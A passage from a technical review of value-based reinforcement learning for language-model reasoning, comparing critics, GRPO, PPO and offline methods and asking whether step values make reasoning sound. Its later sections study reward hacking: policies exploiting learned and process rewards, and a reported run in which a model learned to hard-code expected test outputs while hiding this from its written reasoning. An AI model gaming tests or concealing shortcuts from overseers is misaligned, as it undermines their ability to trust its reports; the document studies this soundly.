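| GRPO with SAO's limit on stale tokens | 93.5 | 70.8 |
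| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| SAO with one critic update per policy update instead of two | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO with all of the critic's layers in training | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| SAO with a running average of rewards instead of a critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

SAO led GRPO by about four points on each test, but with either altered version of its critic, it scored below GRPO on one of the two. A single training choice can therefore remove a critic's advantage. Replacing the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for each question worked much worse, and the model scored about the same as before reinforcement learning (80.4% and 53.3%). On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, SAO scored 29.8% and GRPO 27.0%.

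Hou and colleagues also tried giving each of the agent's turns a single value. After 400 training steps, the best of these versions scored 87.3% on AIME 2025 and 62.8% on BeyondAIME, compared with 89.8% and 66.8% when the critic valued every token. A turn can contain a lot of reasoning, so this is evidence against coarse steps, not step values in general.

Qi and colleagues compared a critic that used one response per question with Dr. GRPO, which used 16. They gave both methods the same total number of responses. On about 40,000 mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with the critic. Qwen3-30B-A3B also did better with the critic on a different problem set, but the two methods did about equally well on its base version. When a language model graded open-ended responses against written criteria, the critic made learning faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up.

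Their results also depended on implementation details. A critic-based baseline that already had separate, length-dependent settings of $\lambda$ stopped improving Qwen3-30B-A3B's AIME accuracy after the first 100 training steps. The successful version differed only in keeping the critic's predictions within the range of possible rewards and not dividing each batch's advantages by their standard deviation. When a policy solves almost all its training problems, the remaining advantages are small and mostly noise, and dividing them by their small standard deviation turns them into large updates. Wei and colleagues rescaled PPO's advantages in this way, so a better version of PPO might have kept its lead at larger batch sizes.

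Neither SAO's comparison with GRPO nor the one by Qi and colleagues includes the critic's computation. In the terminal experiments, GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute than PPO with the same number of attempts, which suggests that the critic increased the compute for a run by 22% to 41%. SAO updates its critic twice for every policy update, which would increase the compute further.

### What model developers use in 2026

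Some published training methods for agents, which are models that use software to carry out long tasks, use critics again. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Chinese company Z.ai trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO but switched to PPO with a critic for GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. The attempts had become so long that Z.ai divided each one into pieces, which made them harder to compare with a group average. Hou and colleagues confirm that Z.ai used SAO to train the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's successor still uses the method.

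A group average works as a baseline because all the responses start from the same text. Once an agent has summarised its earlier work to save space, its next segment starts from a summary that no other attempt shares, but a critic can still estimate the value of each segment on its own. *CompactionRL* (2026) uses PPO to train agents that summarise their work like this. It raised GLM-4.5-Air's scores from 59.8 to 66.4 on one benchmark and from 21.3 to 26.2 on another, although these gains come from the whole method, not just the critic.

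The final training stage of *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model for workplace tasks, combines CompactionRL with SAO. Its critic starts as a copy of the policy, trains alone at first, and then receives two updates for each policy update. The outcome's weight at the first token is about 51%, the highest of the three that Wei and colleagues tested.

GRPO is still used for agents too. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) fine-tunes a model for long research tasks on example solutions, then applies GRPO. The developers who returned to critics did so because their models' attempts were too long or too fragmented to compare in groups. Their choice is weaker evidence that critics improve ordinary mathematical reasoning, where sampling a group of answers is easy.

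### How stored responses go stale

Online training has to keep generating text, with or without a critic. Generation is slower than training because a language model writes one token at a time but can train on all the tokens of a finished response together. Agents also have to wait for the software they use. In *PEARL* (2026), a study of how to speed up such training, generating attempts at software-repair tasks took 81.8% of total time, even though generation had four times as many GPUs as training. Wei and colleagues put generation at about 80% of GRPO's GPU-hours in their terminal runs.

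Offline training reuses stored responses instead of generating new ones, but these become less useful as the policy changes. Some contain mistakes the policy no longer makes, and none contain mistakes it has started making since. Stored values can also go out of date. In the worked example, the sign error lowered the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.10. Suppose the policy later learns to check its answers, and the two values rise to 0.85 and 0.60. The error now lowers the chance of success by only 0.25, but the stored target is still −0.65. With $\beta = 0.1$, DVO would continue to push the step towards 0.0015 times its original probability, although the correct factor under the new values is 0.08.

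Exact soft values would avoid this problem because they depend on the reward and the frozen reference model, not on the policy being trained. A policy trained on a large enough set of stored responses could therefore in principle become optimal. But methods such as DVO use average values instead, and a stored set covers only a tiny part of the responses a policy might generate.

Reweighting old responses helps only a little. If the policy makes each token of a 1,000-token response 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times as likely. Weights that large would let a few responses dominate training, so DQO caps them. Reweighting also cannot add responses that the old policy never generated.

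A new round of sampling provides such responses and also makes more questions useful. If a policy solves a question 1% of the time, eight attempts have only an 8% chance of including a correct one. Once training has raised its success rate to 10%, eight new attempts have a 57% chance. Without new sampling, the data for most such questions would still contain only failures.

More training on the same responses is not a substitute for generating new ones. Oh and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply after about 14,000 steps of their simple offline method, as correct solutions became less likely along with incorrect ones. Accuracy stayed fairly stable over the same period with FPA, their improved method, so training on old data does not always cause a collapse. They also suspect that training on another model's responses lowers accuracy. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 4.5 points less when trained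 with FPA on the Step-DPO pairs, which it had not written, than on its own solutions, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

Current online systems also train on slightly old responses. Wei and colleagues allowed the policy to be up to four updates ahead of the version that generated an attempt, and *Occamy-1.0* used a limit of three. SAO ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated it. In the mathematics runs, it kept only tokens that were between 0.7 and 6 times as likely as before. Offline and online training therefore differ only in degree, and the practical choice is how often to replace the data.

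### Offline, repeated and online training compared

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu, Fu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO in all their experiments, which included programming problems with automatic tests. But DPO learned mainly from stored preference pairs and PPO from new responses, so the result could reflect this difference in data as much as the choice of method.

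Online DPO helps to separate the two explanations. The current policy generates several responses to each question, a program checks them, and a correct and an incorrect response form a pair for the usual DPO loss. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They compared online DPO with offline DPO, GRPO and intermediate versions that updated the response generator only at set intervals during training.

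The starting model solved about 47% of 500 MATH problems. Offline DPO raised this to about 54%, and GRPO raised it to about 58%. The online and intermediate versions of DPO reached 57% to 59%, even when the generator stayed the same for 100 steps at a time. Most of offline DPO's disadvantage in this experiment therefore came from its old data, not its loss. Updating the generator occasionally was enough to remove the disadvantage, which supports training in repeated rounds, as DVO does.

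Online DPO does not always match GRPO. In the GN-IVO experiments, it did worse with two responses per question than GRPO did with more. If a policy solves a question 20% of the time, two responses include both a correct and an incorrect answer 32% of the time, and eight responses do so 83% of the time. DPO may have done worse because fewer of its questions produced a correct and an incorrect response to pair.

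Improved offline training can still be faster than online training. FPA matched the online method DAPO in about three hours instead of 17. One of those three hours went to generating data that can be reused, so trying five settings would take about 11 hours with FPA and 85 with DAPO, if every run took as long as the first. This compares only the time needed to reach one score with one 4-billion-parameter model, and doesn't show which method would do better with a much larger budget.

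### DVO at equal compute

No published study appears to have compared DVO with PPO or GRPO at equal compute. DVO's developers claim that it uses samples more efficiently than GRPO, but this doesn't show which performs better for the same compute, because DVO's search generates much more text than the policy trains on.

Two related methods, TBRM and GN-IVO, beat GRPO in comparisons that matched the number of responses but not total computation. Both generated new responses throughout training, so neither result shows whether offline value matching can compete with online training.

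DVO may use a lot of compute when the search is included. Each search can generate as much text as 50 full solutions, while GRPO with eight responses per question would generate less than a sixth of that. DVO avoids training a critic alongside the policy and makes several passes over its data, but those savings are in training, which usually takes less compute than generating text. Like FPA, DVO would be most worthwhile if a developer reused one set of search trees for many training runs. The values in those trees would describe the policy that built them, so they would suit a first round of training better than later ones.

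## Do step values make reasoning more reliable?

Training with step values usually produces more correct answers, but there is little evidence that it produces sounder reasoning. A step value predicts the final result, so a wrong step lowers the value only if it makes a wrong answer more likely.

### What "reliable" can mean

Reliable reasoning could mean that more of a model's answers are correct (accuracy), that the model gives the same correct answer every time (consistency), that it reaches its correct answers through valid steps (soundness), or that it still does well on unfamiliar problems (generalisation). Each of these can improve without the others.

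Suppose one model has a 60% chance of solving each problem, while another always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. Both are 60% accurate. But if a user asks each question twice, the first model is right both times in 36% of cases and the second in 60%. A majority vote over many samples would greatly improve the first model's accuracy but wouldn't change the second's.

The experiments on DVO, OREO, TPPO and SP³O scored the policies mainly by accuracy, but some also tested generalisation. For example, Wang and colleagues trained TPPO on mathematics and found that it also beat PPO on science questions, school and professional exams, and a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks.

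Few training studies report consistency directly, but repeated sampling gives some evidence. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after online training on outcomes. The trained model did better when each model had a few attempts at a problem, but the untrained model caught up and sometimes overtook it when one right answer in up to 1,024 attempts counted as solving the problem. Judging by final answers alone, training mainly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. The soundness of the reasoning is harder to measure because someone has to read the steps.

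### Process and outcome feedback

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of feedback on steps with feedback on answers. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's grade-school problems. For outcome feedback, the model started from five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right final answer. For process feedback, it learned to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. Annotators then checked 200 correct answers from each version for wrong steps.

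Uesato and colleagues also trained two scorers. One learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right, which makes it a value model. The other learned from human judgements of whether the steps so far were correct. They used the scorers to help choose among 96 solutions at test time and, in some runs, to choose the solutions or steps that the policy trained on.

| Training | Answer chosen by | Wrong answers (%) | Correct answers with a wrong step (%) |
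|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 (4.8–18.0) |
| Outcome feedback | Value model | 16.6 | 12.4 (2.1–22.8) |
| Solutions that the value model rated highest | Value model | 13.8 | 5.5 (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitating human solutions | Value model | 14.8 | 4.4 (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitating human solutions | Step scorer | 14.1 | 3.5 (0.5–6.5) |
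| Imitation, then steps that the step scorer rated highest | Step scorer | 12.9 | 3.8 (0.5–7.1) |

The lower end of each range counts only the solutions that both annotators faulted, and the upper end counts those that at least one faulted. The ranges are wide and many overlap. Still, the first two rows differ by only about one point in wrong answers, while the outcome-trained model had a wrong step behind nearly twice as many of its correct answers. One such problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and then gave the correct total, 12.

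The fourth row is the best evidence that a value model can improve soundness. When the value model chose the training solutions, 5.5% of correct answers had a wrong step in their reasoning, compared with 12.4% when the only test was the final answer. Choosing solutions this way required no human judgements of steps. The value model's predictions also agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the outcomes it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising valid steps was easier for the network than working out the answer.

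They warn that this result may not carry over to other tasks, because in simple mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. The experiment also used the value model to select whole solutions, not to assign credit to single steps, so it doesn't show that crediting single steps makes reasoning sounder.

The scorers also made answers more dependable by identifying questions for a model to decline. When the model that imitated human solutions could decline the 30% of questions on which the step scorer was least confident, its error rate fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. The same rule cut errors about fivefold for models trained by imitation and about threefold for the outcome-trained model. But on the less familiar pre-algebra problems from MATH, every version got 60% to 70% wrong, with no clear pattern by type of feedback.

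### Audits after outcome training

Training on outcomes should make sound reasoning more common, provided that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. Wen and colleagues prove this for GRPO's average update with large groups. Let $p$ be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ their success rate and $\beta$ the success rate of the rest (not the penalty strength here). Before GRPO rescales the rewards, the average credit is

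$$(1-p)(\alpha-\beta) \ \text{for sound solutions}, \qquad -p\,(\alpha-\beta) \ \text{for unsound ones}$$

If half the solutions are sound, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.3, sound solutions receive an average credit of +0.30 and flawed ones −0.30. The size of these credits depends on the gap between the two success rates. If the policy improves until $\alpha$ is 1.0 and $\beta$ is 0.9, the credits shrink to +0.05 and −0.05. All the answers are then correct in 66% of groups of eight, and GRPO makes no update from those groups, even if half of their solutions contain a mistake.

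Accurate step values would not restore the missing pressure, because they are averages of the same outcomes. A perfect value model would score the two kinds of solution 1.0 and 0.9, leaving the same small gap. It could locate changes in the chance of success more precisely, but it would not detect mistakes that do not change that chance.

Wen and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They reproduced the online method DAPO and had a separate 8-billion-parameter model check the reasoning several times. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose slowly from the start of training. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. When success required both a right answer and sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead of the untrained one on AIME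 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts. So some of the untrained model's apparent ability to catch up with more attempts came from right answers with flawed reasoning.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined these flaws in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. Four annotators read solutions from Qwen3-4B-Base after PPO training on outcomes. In some solutions, the model tested a rule on a few cases and then claimed it held generally. In others, it divided by a quantity without checking that it was nonzero. In a "miracle step", the correct result appears with no valid derivation. For example, on a problem about unknown functions, the model tried two wrong guesses, wrote down the correct pair without explanation, checked it for $n = 1$ and claimed it was the only answer.

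Mang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised some of these answers. When they made it answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the model did not always reach its answer through the steps it wrote.

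They then replaced the outcome reward with a score from 0 to 10 for the whole solution. A trained scorer assigned it using a marking scheme that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for each problem. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and unchecked conditions from 232 to 113, while errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to longer, more detailed solutions. The share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one sound and correct solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini also judged these results and could have favoured a policy trained on its marking schemes, although a manual check found no such preference.

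The outcome-trained policy in this study used PPO, which normally has a critic, so a value model evidently does not prevent miracle steps. It is unclear whether the critic made these steps more or less common, because there was no matching run without one.

Soundness can be much higher on formal tasks. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) audits 1,768 correct solutions to logic problems from a model trained only on final answers. Of about 89,000 steps, 94.6% followed logically from the premises. Solutions averaged about 50 steps, of which about 2.7 did not follow. In 89.4% of the solutions, the earlier steps were enough to establish the final answer, and some of the rest may have been valid arguments that skipped a step.

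Valid steps may still have little influence on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut the model's reasoning short at each token and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. The reasoning's effect on the answer fell during training on 19 of the tasks, and on 18 it was almost zero by the end. In a separate test, it became harder for a second model to recover the answer from the reasoning alone on 17 of the 40 tasks.

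Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended low, training the model to answer directly gave similar accuracy. A value model would help little on such tasks. If the policy's answer is already fixed before the first step, the chance of success hardly changes from step to step, so no step gets much credit.

### Why a value is not a correctness score

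A wrong step can still have a high value because the policy often recovers from it. Suppose a policy has a 0.90 chance of solving a problem just before it writes that 7 × 8 = 54. It corrects the error in 80% of continuations and solves the problem in 90% of those. When it doesn't correct the error, it fails. The value after the false statement is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

A valid step can have a low value because the policy often fails to complete the solution from there. Suppose a counting problem allows two valid methods. The policy lists the cases 75% of the time and succeeds in 70% of those attempts. Otherwise it starts on an algebraic method, which it completes correctly only 10% of the time. The value at the start is 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.55, and choosing the algebraic method lowers it to 0.10. A scorer that treated only steps with values above 0.5 as correct would reject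 this valid method, but it would accept a wrong step such as 7 × 8 = 54 if the policy usually recovered from the error.

The change in value is more informative in the first example, where the slip lowers the value by 0.18, but not in the second, where the valid choice lowers it by 0.45. With $\beta = 0.1$, DVO's target would make the algebraic method about one hundredth as likely as before. This would improve the policy's current accuracy but discourage a method it might have learned to use.

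Some wrong steps don't lower the value. Mang and colleagues describe a solution that finds $x = -5$ instead of 5, but the question asks only for $|x|$, so the final answer is still correct. A miracle step, which reaches a correct answer without justification, can even have the highest credit in the solution. If the policy has a 0.20 chance of success and then writes a memorized correct answer, the value might jump to 0.98. GRPO would spread its credit over the whole solution, while accurate step values would assign most of it to the unjustified line. More precise credit could therefore reinforce such shortcuts more strongly.

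A step's value falls when the policy makes an error it can't recover from, but trained critics often miss these errors, and early in a solution their predictions mostly reflect the question. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a well-trained critic on the first 1,024 tokens of 1,024 solutions. Differences between problems accounted for 98% of the variation in its predictions. It ranked a successful attempt above an unsuccessful one at the same problem 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose to 84%.

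Zhang recommends distinguishing between how well a step predicts success, how plausible it looks and how much it caused the outcome. A critic or process reward model can't be assumed to measure any of these reliably until its scores have been checked, for example against continuations sampled from the same point.

### Values as rewards

A value model's errors are more harmful when its output is used as the reward than when it is used as a baseline. Suppose a policy can finish a solution briefly or at length and succeeds 60% of the time either way, but the value model scores brief endings at 0.8 and long ones at 0.6. If the scores are used as a baseline, the errors cancel on average and training favours neither ending. If they are used as the reward, brief endings receive 0.2 more, so the policy learns to be brief and its reward rises without any gain in accuracy.

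Shan and colleagues prefer value models to process reward models because, at $\lambda = 1$, using a value model as a baseline leaves the average objective unchanged, so the policy gains nothing by exploiting its errors.

Li and colleagues tested what happens without that protection. They trained a critic during an ordinary PPO run on about 560,000 checked solutions, froze it, and used its prediction at the end of each new solution as the only reward. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic gave longer ones lower scores. In an early run that did not correct for this bias, responses became 73% shorter within 100 training steps and accuracy fell by 17 points.

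They then tried correcting the score for length and replacing it with a reward of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2026, where the policy started at 21.2%.

| Reward | Best score (%) | Final score (%) | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked answers (PPO) | 25.0 | 21.7 | Little change |
| Critic's score, no correction | 23.8 | 17.1 | 35% shorter |
| Critic's score, corrected for length | 29.2 | 16.2 | 34% longer |
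| Critic's score, corrected and made binary (mean of three runs) | 25.7 | 21.2 | 2–7% shorter |

Training with the corrected continuous score first raised the policy's performance above PPO's, then dropped it well below its starting point. By the end, 97% of training responses hit the length limit, and a typical response stated its answer 68 times, up from about twice at the start. This happened because the policy had moved to a kind of text the critic had not trained on, not because the critic had become worse at ranking solutions.

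The binary reward remained stable because a solution above the threshold gains nothing from a higher score. But on AIME 2026, neither the binary runs nor PPO finished much above where they started. Across four tests, the binary runs averaged 41.1% and PPO 41.8%, compared with 40.0% before training. The binary reward also became more lenient. At first it accepted up to one percentage point more solutions than were correct, and by step 300 about five points more. The binary runs' high of 29.2% is less impressive than it looks because it comes from one evaluation of 240 attempts and exceeds PPO's best by ten correct answers.

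Li and colleagues checked only final answers, so their experiment doesn't directly measure whether the reasoning was sound. They also report majority votes over 16 samples, which partly measure consistency, and PPO and the binary reward scored similarly on these.

DVO falls between the two uses of a value. An error in an estimated value goes straight into the policy's training target and doesn't cancel out as an error in a baseline would. But the tree search calculates its values from checked answers, and they stay fixed while the policy trains, so the policy can't raise them by finding text that a network scores too highly. A value network that labelled fresh solutions in every round would offer less protection against this.

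### Exploiting process rewards

Process rewards score the soundness of the reasoning directly, but this gives the policy a different signal to exploit. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported that a reward model trained on step labels was much more reliable than one trained on outcomes, but left open whether this would hold outside mathematics. A scorer that chooses well among finished solutions can also fail once a policy is trained to maximise its scores.

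The simplest way for a policy to exploit step rewards is to write more steps. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) uses a process reward equal to the share of a solution's steps that match calculations in a reference solution, and warns that such a reward can encourage surplus steps. A solution with three matching steps out of four scores 0.75. If the policy could add four more matching steps by repeating itself, the score would rise to 0.88 without the mistake being fixed. Adding up step values is worse, because twenty steps valued at 0.8 each earn twice as much as ten. Rewarding changes in value avoids this problem, because a step that leaves the value unchanged earns no reward.

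Policies can also learn to write text that only looks right. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that step scores can reward fluent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. Its method shifts the scores of the wrong solutions to each question so that they average zero. For example, three wrong solutions with scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 would get +0.2, 0 and −0.2. This preserves the differences between wrong solutions while giving them no net reward as a group.

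Other remedies also rely more on checking the final answer. *VeriGate* (2026) combines step scores with the outcome reward, because process reward models can be biased and exploited, while a trustworthy answer checker is hard to exploit. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) uses the first wrong step in a failed solution to decide what to penalise, sparing the valid steps before it.

These methods protect the accuracy of answers better than the soundness of the reasoning. Centring the scores of wrong solutions, or finding the first error in one, does not address wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. Checking the steps themselves would cover both cases. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns a model's reasoning into explicit logical steps that can be verified whether or not the answer is right. Average results on six logic benchmarks improved by 6.39% with Qwen3 and 5.00%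 with Llama-3.1. Most reasoning outside logic and formal mathematics is harder to put into a form that a program can check.

### Does pressure on written steps hide misconduct?

Rewarding or penalising written reasoning can also make it less honest. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but this did not mean that it took fewer, because the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

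An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive arises. A model has to repair a program and gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass. An honest repair passes 50% of the time, while writing the expected outputs into the program passes 95% of the time. If developers subtract 0.3 whenever the reasoning mentions this shortcut, the average reward is 0.50 for an honest repair, 0.65 for taking the shortcut and mentioning it, and 0.95 for taking it without mentioning it. The penalty therefore teaches the model to leave the shortcut out of its reasoning. Raising the penalty to 0.6 would make taking the shortcut openly worse than an honest repair, but taking it silently would still earn the most.

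Values learned from outcomes don't give the model an incentive to hide the shortcut. After the shortcut, the chance of passing the tests is 0.95 whether or not the model mentions it, so an accurate value is the same in both cases. That value still rewards the shortcut, because the tests accept it. Step values therefore have every weakness of the outcome check, and could help the policy learn to exploit those weaknesses faster.

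The distinction is less clear for a trained value network, whose scores can depend on irrelevant features of the model's text. Such a network does not push the policy toward particular wording on average when used as a baseline at $\lambda = 1$, but it does when used as a reward, as the critic's bias about length showed. If solutions that expressed doubt had failed more often in the network's training data, a policy trained to maximise its score might learn to stop expressing doubt.

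Uesato and colleagues argue for process feedback in a way that seems to conflict with this. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction might learn to steer them towards wishes that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its merits, the action earns no extra reward from later changes in the users. This argument concerns feedback on actions. In a mathematics problem, the written steps are the action, so feedback on them is feedback on the action, but in the program repair, the action is the change to the code. The reasoning there is only an account of that change, and the model can alter the account without changing what it does.

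This complicates the remedies for unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues' marking schemes reward the written solution. Yu and colleagues also added rewards for reasoning that affects the answer and for reasoning from which another model can recover the answer. Both qualities improved without reducing accuracy. Briefly training the model to imitate good solutions before the outcome training also helped, and this doesn't reward the wording. But neither study's main measures would reveal whether a model had learned to leave something out.

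No published experiment appears to have tested whether training with outcome-based step values leads to less concealment than training with process rewards. Google's figures come from an accident in a single run and concern a penalty on the text. They support caution about judging written reasoning, but they do not measure the effect of step values on it.
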